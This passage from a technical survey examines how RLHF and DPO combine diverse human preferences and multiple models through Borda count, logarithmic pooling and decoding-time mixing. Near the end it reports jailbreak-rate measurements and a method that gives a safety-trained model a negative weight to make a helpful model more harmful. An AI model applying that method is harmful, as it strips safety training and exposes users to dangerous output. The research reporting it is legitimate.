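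Majority voting does not fully explain the difference. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example where the majority prefers the response with the higher average utility in every pair, but the fitted reward still ranks some responses wrongly. They attribute this to how Borda count treats extreme utilities. It effectively replaces each person's utility for a response with the share of responses that person likes less, which cannot exceed one however strongly the person feels. They note that this limit can also be an advantage, because catering to a small group with the most extreme preferences would be dangerous.

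The two rankings agree if people's deviations from the average utility are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, and if the shape of that distribution meets a mild condition. These assumptions describe careless clicking reasonably well, but they fit badly when disagreement concentrates on particular responses, as with the Pell Grants.

Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which some labels reward helpfulness and others harmlessness to test the effect of mixing preferences. They measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful response to a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. The rate was 52.4% for a model trained on the helpfulness labels, 3.7% for one trained on the harmlessness labels, and 25.1% for one trained on both. Their alternative learns a distribution of utilities for each response instead of a single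 number. Scoring responses by a pessimistic estimate from that distribution cut the rate to 13.4% in the best version, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The experiment mixed labels made under two different instructions, so it is less direct evidence about people with different values.

### How the choice of comparisons affects the result

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the Borda result to direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO skips the reward model and fits the policy so that its implied reward, β log(π/π_ref), best explains the comparisons. When labels from different people are mixed, this implied reward also follows Borda count.

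They illustrate a consequence with three equally common types of people who read summaries of different lengths.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward for type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Borda count | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.499 |

Borda count narrowly favours the medium summary, which no type likes strongly. The logarithmic pool of the three Luce distributions gives it 26% and the other two summaries 37% each. Logarithmic pooling favoured the compromise letter B in the earlier example because both sources liked it nearly as much as their favourite, but types A and B like the medium summary much less than theirs.

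A response's Borda count also depends on which alternatives it is compared with. In another of their examples, increasing one response's share of the comparisons from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data. The average reward does not depend on these shares.

Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effect in 1,519 survey questions from the Pew Research Center, estimating political groups' rewards from their answers. Changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. The respondents did not make pairwise comparisons, so these figures depend on the model used to turn survey answers into rewards.

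*Distortion* measures how much average utility a method can lose in the worst case, compared with the best available policy. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) finds that RLHF has higher distortion than Nash learning from human feedback, which achieves the best possible guarantee. RLHF's distortion has no upper limit if the two responses in a comparison are not independent draws from the same distribution.

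### What anonymous comparisons can reveal

Collecting more anonymous labels would not solve the problem. The three annotators in the earlier table prefer a to b with probabilities 0.99, 0.20 and 0.20. Their labels favour a only 46% of the time, although their average reward is higher for a. If everyone in another population preferred a with probability 0.46, their labels would also favour a 46% of the time, but their average reward would be higher for b. We cannot distinguish these populations, however many labels we collect, unless we can tell which labels come from the same person.

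Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a version of this impossibility for people who always pick the response they prefer. Shirali and colleagues extended it to any continuous model of choice, including Bradley-Terry. Learning the average reward therefore requires further assumptions, such as the one about similar deviations, or some information about who gave which label.

Shirali and colleagues link pairs of labels from the same person to estimate how much reward differences vary from person to person, then correct DPO for that variance. The correction is approximate. In a small simulation, it moved the policy towards the optimum for the average reward, but the policy did not reach it.

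With a label from every type of person on every pair, they can learn the average reward exactly by keeping only the pairs on which everyone agrees. If person i prefers a to b with probability pᵢ, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{all prefer } a \mid \text{all agree}) = \frac{\prod_i p_i}{\prod_i p_i + \prod_i (1-p_i)}$$

This is the plain product from earlier, which adds the log-odds. For annotators with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.40, it gives 0.985. Dividing the summed log-odds by the number of types averages them, which gives the logarithmic pool, here 0.89. Their training loss includes this division.

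The method throws away the labels on which these two annotators disagree, about 60% of the labels for the pair. With ten types who each have a 60% chance of preferring a, fewer than 1% of the labels would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, no loss of this general form can use the disagreements and still reliably find the right policy. They suggest training a reward model for each type, averaging the rewards and relabelling the data, which avoids discarding labels but needs more training and storage.

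The unanimity method was tested on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the true average reward in 89.6% of test cases, compared with 93.9% for the unanimity method. For DPO, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. The experiment resampled the simulated labels until all three types agreed, so it does not show how the method performs when unanimous labels are scarce.

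Another option is to ask each person the same question several times. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study rankings of AI models by average utility. Suppose a person compares the same pair d times and a wins W of the comparisons. One of their methods estimates the person's log-odds as

$$H_W - H_{d-W}, \qquad H_k = 1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1k, \qquad H_0 = 0$$

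If the person prefers a with probability p, the expected value of this estimate is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k}$$

These are the first d terms of a series that adds up to the log-odds. With one comparison per person, the expected estimate is 2p − 1, so averaging over people gives the same ranking as mixed labels. More comparisons per person move the average towards the logarithmic pool. For someone who prefers *a* 90% of the time, the expected estimate is 0.80 after one comparison, 1.72 after five and 2.16 after twenty, while the true log-odds are 2.20.

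Aiyer and Shao prove that order log(1/Δ) repetitions for each person and task are both sufficient and necessary, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between two models. Averaging ordinary estimates restricted to the permitted range of utilities would need at least order 1/Δ² repetitions. Another method that randomises the number of repetitions needs only a constant number on average. All these results assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1 and that the same known number converts utilities into choice probabilities for everyone. That assumption settles how to compare people's reward scales, which is one of the hard parts in practice.

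Existing datasets contain few repeated votes by the same person on the same task. Aiyer and Shao cite an early 2024 dataset from Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots, with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. That is an average of fewer than three votes per user, usually on different tasks.

### Park and colleagues' family of rules

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, consider a whole family of ways to combine people, indexed by a number α. For N people with equal weights, the combined reward is

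$$R_\alpha(x) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i e^{\alpha r_i(x)}\right)$$

R_α approaches the average reward as α approaches 0, the lowest reward anyone gives the response as α falls towards minus infinity, and the highest as α rises towards infinity. Park and colleagues derive the family from six axioms of social choice theory, although one of them, which favours more equal rewards, rules out positive α.

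A matching family combines probabilities:

$$P_\alpha(x) \;\propto\; \left(\sum_i p_i(x)^\alpha\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

This is the same kind of family that Razafindralambo and colleagues studied for forecasts, with the logarithmic pool at α = 0 and the linear pool at α = 1. *Hellinger Multimodal Variational Autoencoders* (2026) uses it with α = 0.5 to combine distributions inside a generative model, which suggests that pools between these two can also be practical.

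Park and colleagues' theorem states that the two families match when people follow the Luce model. Combining rewards and then converting them into probabilities should give the same result as converting first and then combining. Substituting the Luce distribution into the second formula gives

$$P_\alpha(x) \;\propto\; \left(\sum_i Z_i^{-\alpha}\,e^{\alpha r_i(x)}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

When α is not 0, the constants Zᵢ act as unequal weights on the people, unless the constants are all equal, in which case they drop out. When α is 0, they always drop out, as in the proof for average rewards.

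The theorem assumes that everyone's rewards share a lower bound, and the proof then treats the normalising constants Z as equal, which does not follow. Suppose person 1 gives a and b rewards of 2 and 0, and person 2 gives them 0 and 1. Both people's lowest reward is 0, but Z is 8.39 for person 1 and 3.72 for person 2.

| Combined probability of a | α = 0 | α = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Combine the probabilities | 0.62 | 0.57 |
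| Combine the rewards | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Add 1 to both of person 2's rewards, then combine the rewards | 0.62 | 0.55 |

Adding 1 to both of person 2's rewards doesn't change person 2's choices, but when α is 1 it changes which of the two options has the higher combined reward. The theorem is correct when α is 0, but for other values of α it needs the stronger assumption that the normalising constants are equal.

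Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of rewards, plus a constant, give the same ranking for every set of rewards consistent with people's choices. Comparisons cannot reveal a constant added to all of one person's rewards, so a rule that depends on that constant has no well-defined answer. This is an argument for α = 0 within Park and colleagues' family, though it does not determine the weights or the scales.

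### Pooling opinions before training

Park and colleagues also propose a training method called Probabilistic Opinion Pooling DPO (POP-DPO), which differs from ordinary DPO only in how it produces the labels.

1. Each annotator gives a probability for each of two answers to a question, such as 70% and 30%, instead of picking one.
2. The algorithm combines these probabilities using the rule for a chosen α.
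3. It draws the winning answer at random from the combined distribution and treats the other as the loser.
4. It updates the policy with the usual DPO loss, then repeats the process.

With α = 1, the draws have the same probabilities as mixed labels. With α = 0, the log-odds of each draw equal the average of the annotators' log-odds. In that case, if every annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model and the reference stays fixed, perfect training would produce the RLHF optimum for the average reward, which is also the logarithmic pool of the annotators' individual policies.

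POP-DPO avoids the impossibility result for anonymous comparisons because it asks each person for a probability instead of only a choice. One such answer provides the information that Aiyer and Shao estimate from repeated comparisons. But the method needs several annotators to judge the same pair. When α is 0, as in any logarithmic pool, one annotator can veto an option by giving it probability 0, and tiny probabilities can strongly affect the result.

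Park and colleagues did not test POP-DPO in their experiments, and no later test appears to have been published. They tested personal reward models instead, training them on 5,373 comparisons of text summaries from each of five annotators. On Llama 3 8B, models that learned features together with each annotator's tastes predicted choices better than one model for everyone. They also trained models on rewards for accuracy, coverage and coherence, combined using several values of α, but reported only sample outputs. These results suggest that models can learn individual rewards when each annotator supplies thousands of labels, but they do not establish which α works best.

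### Strategic reporting

People who know that a developer will pool their answers may exaggerate. Suppose two annotators prefer a with probabilities 0.6 and 0.2, and each wants the pool to be as close as possible to their own view. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool of their honest answers is 0.38. The first annotator can move it to 0.6 by reporting 0.9.

| First annotator's report | Logarithmic pool | Linear pool |
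| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 (honest) | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.595 |
| 0.999 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

Under the linear pool, an annotator with half the weight can never move the result by more than 0.5. The logarithmic pool has no such limit. If ten annotators have equal weight and nine honest ones each put the probability of a at 0.2, the tenth could still raise the logarithmic pool to 0.6 by giving b a probability of about one in 15 million. The same annotator could not raise the linear pool above 0.28.

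If both annotators exaggerate, each has a reason to exaggerate more than the other. Limiting reports to between 1% and 99% would stop the escalation, but one annotator would then report 1% and the other 99%, and the pool would be 0.5 instead of the 0.38 that honest reports would give.

Other rules also give people a reason to misreport. Park and colleagues give an example for the rule with α at minus infinity, which takes the lowest probability anyone gives each answer and rescales these to sum to one. Suppose there are two answers, and one annotator gives the first a probability of 0.6 while everyone else gives it 0.2. By reporting about 0.87 instead, that annotator can move the result from one third to 0.6, however many others there are. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count also rewards misreporting, so current reward models are vulnerable too.

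### Payments for truthful reports

Park and colleagues propose charging annotators for their effect on others, using the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism from auction theory. Each annotator has a distance dᵢ between their own view and the pooled result. The rule picks the pool P that minimises the total distance, and annotator i pays

$$c_i = \sum_{j\neq i} d_j(P) \;-\; \min_{q}\sum_{j\neq i} d_j(q)$$

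This is how much worse off the others are than they would be if the rule ignored annotator i. Only the first sum depends on i's report. Annotator i therefore wants to minimise their own distance plus everyone else's, which is what the rule does if i reports honestly.

The distance has to match the pool. Park and colleagues state that KL divergence leads to the logarithmic pool, but the order they write, KL(source‖pool), gives the linear pool. With the order corrected to KL(pool‖source), the first annotator's costs in the example are:

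| Report | Pool | Distance from own view | Payment | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 (honest) | 0.38 | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.184 |
| 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.038 | 0.176 | 0.214 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.382 | 0.382 |

Exaggeration still gets the annotator a better pool, but the payment more than cancels the benefit.

To use the mechanism, the developer has to know how annotators value the pooled result and convert KL divergence into money. The guarantee assumes that each annotator's dissatisfaction equals KL(pool‖source), which, for a Luce distribution, means that the annotator wants a high average reward and varied responses. An annotator who cares only about the reward might still gain by lying. The mechanism also charges people for work that developers normally pay them to do. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose the charges as taxes, or that a large AI company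 could deduct them from annotators' pay. Charging people for honest disagreement might also drive away those with the least common views.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, say payments are often impractical and look for a method that works without them. They first give an example in which a single annotator exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody actually cares about, causing an existing method that maximises average reward to learn an almost worthless policy.

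They also prove that in the worst case, with k annotators, any method that never rewards misreporting does k times worse than the best policy. The proof uses a classic theorem about voting, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed annotator or choose between two fixed options.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that estimates each annotator's reward as a weighted sum of known features, then takes the median weight on each feature instead of the average. If three annotators put weights of 1, 2 and 6 on brevity, and the third exaggerates by claiming 60, the median stays at 2 while the average rises from 3 to 21. They show that the remaining incentive to lie shrinks as annotators label more comparisons, provided that the comparisons cover the whole range of possible policies. The policy approaches the best one as the number of annotators grows, but the number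 of comparisons per annotator has to grow faster than the square of the number of annotators.

These guarantees require that a policy can adjust each feature independently, which is unlikely to hold exactly for features of text such as length and level of detail. Taking medians also loses the equivalence with logarithmic pooling, because the size of an extreme weight doesn't affect the median, whether the annotator is exaggerating or sincere. In the Pell Grant example, the median user would rather not see the information, so taking the median of the users' rewards would leave it out, as Borda count does.

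## Pooling several reward models or language models

Besides combining people's preferences, developers sometimes need to combine models. They may want to fine-tune from two language models with different strengths, or train on one reward for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. The exact solutions to these problems are often logarithmic pools, but the methods used in practice approximate them or deliberately depart from them.

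### Several reference policies

Standard RLHF penalises departure from one reference policy. With K references, a developer can give each its own penalty, using weights w_k that sum to one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)] \;-\; \beta\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)$$

Le, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, applied this objective to language models but considered an exact solution hard to derive. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* derives one in a few lines. The weighted sum of penalties is J₁ from earlier, so it equals the divergence from the references' logarithmic pool plus a constant. The problem is therefore ordinary RLHF with that pool as the reference, and the best policy is

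$$\pi^*(x) \;\propto\; e^{r(x)/\beta}\,\prod_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(x)^{w_k}$$

This is the general externally Bayesian form, with the exponentiated reward as the fixed factor g. Here it pools several models, whereas with a single reference there was almost nothing to pool. If any one of the models gives a response zero probability, the pool does too.

The paper also bounds how far a policy trained on n comparisons can fall short of the optimum. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but it contains a factor of e raised to four times the largest possible reward. For rewards between 0 and 5, that factor is nearly 500 million, so the bound is too loose to be of much use with realistic amounts of data.

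Le and colleagues had solved an easier problem instead. They replaced the average of the log ratios log(π/π_k) with the log of the average ratio, which is never smaller. The solution has the same form, except that the references enter through a weighted harmonic mean:

$$\tilde\pi(x) = \left(\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{w_k}{\pi_k(x)}\right)^{-1}$$

The two solutions can favour different responses. Suppose the two references match the sources in the running example and have equal weights, the reward is 2 for A and 0 for B and C, and beta is 1.

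| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logarithmic pool of the references | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Harmonic mean of the references, rescaled | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Exact optimum | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Le and colleagues' approximation | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Optimum under the swapped penalty | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

The exact policy favours A, while the approximation favours B because it adds a penalty wherever the references disagree. The last row comes from a second result in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*. The swapped penalty combines the references in a linear pool, so the policy keeps any response that at least one of them supports.

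The weights also matter much less with the harmonic mean than with the geometric mean. Le and colleagues report that models from different families can differ by hundreds of units in the log probability they give to the same text. If the difference is 100, cutting the weight of the less favourable model from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the log of the geometric mean by 40, but raises the log of the harmonic mean by only about 1.6, because the harmonic mean stays close to the smallest probability. This may be why Le and colleagues found only minor differences between their automatic weights and the best fixed weights they tried.

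Such large gaps also made training unstable, so Le and colleagues clipped each additional reference's log probability to a range around that of the first. On a small set of mathematical preferences, ordinary DPO picked the preferred response in 54% of test pairs. Adding a second reference from another model family lowered this to 45% without clipping and raised it to 61% with the best clipping setting. In a larger test with three references, the method beat DPO by 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points on average across six benchmarks.

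### Whether several references beat one

A later study, *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (Wu and Echarghaoui, 2025), found less benefit. Wu and Echarghaoui fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, using seven reference models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They objected to Le and colleagues' automatic weights because these depend on the same labelled pair the model is about to learn from, and they proposed four alternatives.

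| Method | How it weights the references |
| --- | --- |
| Le and colleagues' automatic weights | By the gap between a reference's log probabilities for the two responses in the current training pair |
| Validation discrimination | By the average gap on held-out pairs |
| Validation accuracy | By how often a reference ranks held-out pairs correctly |
| Sliding window | By the gap on the previous batch of training pairs |
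| Thompson sampling | One reference per batch, usually one whose earlier batches improved accuracy |

They tested these weights with the harmonic mean and with a weighted sum of separate DPO losses, one per reference. On SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences, all four new methods did better than the automatic weights. But for six of the seven possible references, ordinary DPO with that single reference beat every method that used several. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of general preferences, one combination, which weighted the separate losses by validation accuracy, beat single-reference DPO, but its lead was small compared with the variation between runs. The paper's abstract does not mention this exception. Le and colleagues' method failed on UltraFeedback because the gradients became undefined within five batches.

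The gap between two log probabilities was a poor guide to quality. Phi-3-Medium, the largest reference, was wrong most often but was also the most confident, so the methods based on this gap gave it most of the weight. A reference's own accuracy was not much more useful. Its correlation with the accuracy of the policy trained on that reference was 0.25 on SafeRLHF and 0.06 on UltraFeedback. If the reference mainly keeps the text coherent and the preference data supply most of what the model learns, as Wu and Echarghaoui suggest, then one competent reference is enough.

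The experiment was limited to 5,000 training pairs, a single pass through the data and three to five runs, and the references were mostly similar in accuracy. It measured whether the policy gave the preferred response a higher probability per token, but not the quality of the text the policy generated.

The study also did not test the logarithmic pool, which would be easy to use in DPO because its normalising constant cancels, so the loss needs only the weighted average of the reference models' log probabilities. The exact solution might be more stable than the harmonic mean, but there is little reason so far to expect it to beat a single reference model.

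### Rewards that act as a logical AND

A developer who wants a model to be both helpful and harmless usually trains a reward model for each property and adds the rewards, perhaps with weights. Because the RLHF optimum exponentiates the total, the sum becomes a product with one factor for each property. But a very high score on one property can make up for a very low score on the other.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, transform each reward before adding. They choose a benchmark response for each prompt, with reward r₀, and count a response as good if a person would prefer it to the benchmark. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r(x) − r₀), where σ is the logistic function. The transformed reward is its logarithm:

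$$u(x) = \log\sigma\big(r(x)-r_0\big)$$

Adding these logarithms multiplies the probabilities. If judgements of the properties are independent, given the prompt and response, the product is the probability that the response is good on every property. With a beta of one, the optimal policy is then the reference policy conditioned on the response being good on every property. The earlier objection to treating the reward as evidence no longer applies, because the exponential of the reward is now a probability.

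The next table compares the two methods. The first two rows use Wang and colleagues' numbers, and the third is a more extreme case. The last two columns give the factor by which each method multiplies a response's reference probability before rescaling, when beta is one.

| Chance of being more helpful than the benchmark | Chance of being more harmless | Plain sum | Transformed sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
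| 0.90 | 0.90 | 81 | 0.81 |
| 0.45 | 0.99 | 81 | 0.45 |
| 0.9999 | 0.01 | 101 | 0.01 |

The plain sum multiplies odds, so it gives the first two responses equal weight and gives more to the third, which is almost certainly more harmful than the benchmark. The transformed sum gives the first response 1.8 times the weight of the second and gives the third almost none. None of its factors can exceed one, so high helpfulness cannot offset a failure on harmlessness.

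Both methods multiply distributions, and averaging the rewards instead of adding them would only change the effective beta. The methods differ because the transformation shrinks the gaps between high rewards but barely changes those between very low ones. If one response beats the benchmark 99% of the time and another 99.9%, the second response's advantage is a factor of 10 under the raw reward and 1.01 under the transformed reward.

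Each property's benchmark controls its influence on training, as a weight would in a plain sum. Lowering the benchmark for helpfulness makes it easier for a response to count as helpful, so training concentrates on harmlessness. The method also makes the stronger assumption that the properties are independent. If two reward models measure nearly the same thing and each gives a response a 50% chance of being good, the chance that it is good on both is close to 50%, but the method multiplies the two probabilities and gets 25%.

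Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, using PPO to train it for helpfulness and harmlessness. They counted a response as a win if it beat the original model's median on both properties. The transformed sum won more often than the best weighted sum of raw rewards, and its advantage was largest when the policy had moved far from the reference. The win criterion is itself a logical AND, so it suits the method. But the transformation also helped when they trained on one property at a time, and it reduced shortcuts such as formatting every answer as a list. In a test on helpfulness, subtracting the benchmark alone made no difference, and applying the log-sigmoid step without a per-prompt benchmark made results worse.

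### Combining models as they generate text

Training a new model for each setting is expensive, so developers also combine finished models while they write. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, use this to change beta after training. If π_β is the RLHF optimum for some beta, then the optimum for β/λ is

$$\pi_{\beta/\lambda}(x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1-\lambda}\;\pi_\beta(x)^{\lambda}$$

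The exponents sum to one, so for λ between zero and one this is a logarithmic pool of the reference and the fine-tuned model. In the earlier drink example, pooling the reference equally with the policy for a beta of 1 gives exactly the policy for a beta of 2. Setting λ to 2 puts a weight of −1 on the reference and gives the policy for a beta of 0.5.

Liu and colleagues apply the formula one token at a time by averaging the two models' *logits*, the scores a model converts into next-token probabilities. When they asked a 7-billion-parameter model how to make a fake credit card, it gave instructions at λ = 0, refused at λ = 1 and began to lose coherence at λ = 10. Running two models doubles the time and memory needed, so they suggest using the method to find a promising beta and then retraining at that value.

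*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines models fine-tuned for different rewards. If the models share a reference and a beta, their logarithmic pool is optimal for the average reward, by the same algebra as for several people. At each step, the method chooses the token with the highest weighted product of the models' probabilities. The models must divide text into the same tokens, but they can differ in size.

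The product is the wrong rule for models trained with other penalties. Shi and colleagues give a general formula. For the swapped penalty, it averages the reciprocals of the models' probabilities instead of their logarithms, with an adjustment involving the reference model.

When combining three versions of Llama 2 7B trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, the method achieved 12.8% higher overall reward than averaging the models' parameters. Retraining on a weighted sum of rewards still gave a better balance between harmlessness and humour. Shi and colleagues also combined three Tülu 2 models specialised in coding, safety and general feedback. Higher scores are better except for toxicity.

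| | Coding | Mathematics | Reasoning | Toxicity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding model, 7B | 41.7 | 33.0 | 49.1 | 5.0 |
| Safety model, 13B | 26.2 | 45.5 | 48.3 | 0 |
| General model, 13B | 27.4 | 49.5 | 49.4 | 1.1 |
| Nearly equal weights | 22.0 | 48.5 | 55.7 | 0.01 |
| Weights 0.75, 0.10 and 0.15 | 45.1 | 44.0 | 53.0 | 0.6 |

With most of the weight on the coding model, the combination beat that model on every measure but was still worse than the general model at mathematics. With nearly equal weights, the combination was better than all three models at reasoning but worse than all three at coding. The optimality argument does not apply to this test, because the coding model was trained only on example answers, without a reward or a KL penalty.

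The weights can also be negative, which creates a safety problem. Shi and colleagues combined two models, giving the one trained for helpfulness a weight of 5 and the one trained for safety a weight of −4. The combination had a harmlessness score of −14.88, compared with −8.26 for the helpfulness model alone. Anyone with access to both models' token probabilities could therefore use the safety-trained model to make the other one more harmful.

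More recent work lets the weights change during generation. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates, for each block of text, the weights that would make the combined reward lowest, and tries to do well under them. Since the lowest weighted average of several rewards is the lowest reward, the aim resembles Park and colleagues' rule with α at minus infinity. In tests with up to ten objectives, which were values, rights and duties, the method consistently achieved a higher worst-case reward than uniform weights, although both did worse as the number of objectives grew. The method took less than 4.5% longer per token than comparable decoding methods.

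Researchers have applied similar ideas to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) builds on this work and cites DeRaDiff, a 2026 version of decoding-time realignment for diffusion models.

### Pooling tokens and pooling whole responses

The optimality results for the methods of Liu and colleagues and of Shi and colleagues apply to pooling whole responses, but in practice both methods pool one token at a time. These two ways of pooling can give different results even when the models are perfect.

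Suppose two models each give the first token a 50% chance of being A and a 50% chance of being B. They agree completely about what follows A. After B there are two possible endings, and the first model gives them 90% and 10% while the second gives them 10% and 90%. With equal weights, the pools are:

| | Starts with A | B, first ending | B, second ending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
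| Model 2 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Pool one token at a time | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Pool whole responses | 0.625 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |

To pool whole responses, we take the geometric mean of the two models' probabilities for each response. This gives √(0.45 × 0.05) = 0.15 for each of the two responses that start with B, while the responses that start with A keep their total of 0.50. The sum is 0.80, so after normalizing, the pooled probability that a response starts with A is 0.50/0.80 = 0.625.

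For a first token t and the rest of the response y, the general formula is

$$P(t) \;\propto\; \left[\prod_i p_i(t)^{w_i}\right] Z(t), \qquad Z(t) = \sum_y\prod_i p_i(y\mid t)^{w_i}$$

Token-level pooling leaves out Z(t), which measures how closely the models' predictions for what follows t match. In the example, Z(A) is 1 and Z(B) is 0.6. The probability of a first token is the total probability of all the responses that begin with it, so the omission is another consequence of the logarithmic pool lacking the marginalisation property.

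The missing factor affects how well the policy does on its own objective. Suppose the two models are RLHF optima with a beta of 1, and their shared reference policy gives A 50% and each ending after B 25%. If responses that start with A have a reward of zero under both reward models, each response that starts with B has a reward of −0.51 averaged over the two reward models. Pooling whole responses therefore makes A more likely than B. Pooling tokens produces B half the time, because the models agree on the first token.

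Small disagreements can also add up over a long response. If the models agree perfectly after A, but each of the 200 tokens after B contributes a factor of 0.99 to Z, then Z(B) is about 0.13. Pooling whole responses would give A a probability of 88%, while pooling tokens would still give it 50%.

Calculating Z exactly requires a sum over every possible continuation. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ sequences of 100 tokens. Normalizing a single next-token distribution requires only 32,000 terms, which the models already calculate. Developers could estimate Z by sampling, but if they sampled 20 continuations for each of 10 candidate tokens at every step of a 200-token response, they would have to generate 40,000 in total.

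Some tasks don't need the constant. For example, it cancels when a developer generates a few complete responses and compares them. Shi and colleagues also avoid the constant by looking for the single best response, but they search greedily, one token at a time. If both models gave B 52% in the example and only one response started with A, a greedy search would choose B, even though the response starting with A would be about three times as probable in the pool as either alternative. Shi and colleagues say that greedy search causes little loss in performance, but they list possible degradation from token-level decoding among their limitations.

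The linear pool does not have this problem. After each token, we multiply each model's weight by the probability it gave that token, then rescale the weights to sum to one. Sampling the next token from the linear pool with these updated weights reproduces the linear pool of whole responses exactly, with almost no extra computation.

The effect of the approximation on the logarithmic pool depends on how similar the models are. Liu and colleagues found that their realigned models behaved very much like models retrained at the corresponding beta. They combined a model with a fine-tuned version of itself, so the two probably agreed about most continuations. Models trained separately for conflicting goals are more likely to disagree late in a response, so these results may not carry over to them.

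## Whether the rule is justified for human preferences

Averaging people's rewards gives a logarithmic pool of their preferences, but that doesn't justify averaging the rewards. The axioms behind the rule are about beliefs, so each needs a new argument when the probabilities describe what people would choose. Developers can't avoid the question by ignoring it. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that fitting a reward model to comparisons from diverse people already aggregates their preferences, in a way that is opaque or flawed.

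### What could count as evidence

External Bayesianity requires a likelihood L(x) that multiplies everyone's probability for x. When x is a response such as a condolence letter, it isn't true or false, so L(x) can't be the probability of the evidence if x is true. The common factor has to come from something else.

L could come from ruling a response out. If the family has asked for no religious content and letter C contains a prayer, L is zero for C and one for A and B. People who fit the Luce model keep the same odds between A and B when C is removed, so removing C before or after pooling gives the same result. However, this is true for any positive weights, so it doesn't justify making them sum to one.

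The factor could also come from the developer. Adding the same safety bonus s(x) to everyone's reward multiplies everyone's Luce distribution by exp(s(x)). With a logarithmic pool, the developer gets the same result by adding the bonus to each person's rewards before pooling or adding it once afterward. This is useful for anyone who maintains many personal policies. If the bonus were added before pooling, the plain product would count it once per person. With the linear pool, the two orders would give different results. But the factor is the same for everyone only because the developer imposes it, and it doesn't reflect anything people have learned.

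The closest analogue to the original axiom is learning a fact that matters to the choice, but the analogy fails. Suppose two people both think there is a 50% chance that a bereaved family is religious. If the family is religious, person 1 assigns a letter with a prayer 3 more units of reward than a letter without one, and person 2 assigns it 1 more. If the family is not religious, both people are indifferent between the letters. The expected advantage of the prayer is therefore 1.5 for person 1 and 0.5 for person 2. If evidence raises both people's probability to 80%, the advantages become 2.4 and 0.8. Person 1's odds of choosing the prayer rise by a factor of about 2.5, and person 2's by about 1.35. The two people agree completely about the evidence, but no single L(x) over letters describes its effect on both people's choices.

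Averaging rewards still handles this case consistently, but for a different reason. The average advantage after the evidence is 1.6, which equals the two people's average reward for a religious family, 2, multiplied by their shared probability of 80%. The figures match because the two people have the same beliefs. If person 2 had started at 20%, the same evidence would have raised that probability to 50%, and the average advantage would have risen from 0.85 to 1.45. A group that treated 0.85 as a 42.5% chance of gaining 2, and updated that chance on the evidence, would get 1.49 instead. Bacharach's negative result also concerned people who differ in both beliefs and objectives.

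A new comparison from an annotator also gives the developer evidence about that person's reward, but it gives other people no reason to change their preferences.

### Unanimity

Unanimity preservation is easier to defend for preferences than for beliefs. It failed for the two doctors because each had evidence that the other lacked. Ten people who each mildly prefer letter A do not usually hold ten pieces of evidence that A is better, so the group has no reason to prefer A strongly. Dietrich and List find the axiom very compelling from a procedural perspective, and serving many people with one model is largely a procedural problem. A shared model also needs only what they call a compromise, in which people keep their own opinions and the group acts on the pooled one, rather than a consensus, in which everyone adopts the pooled opinion.

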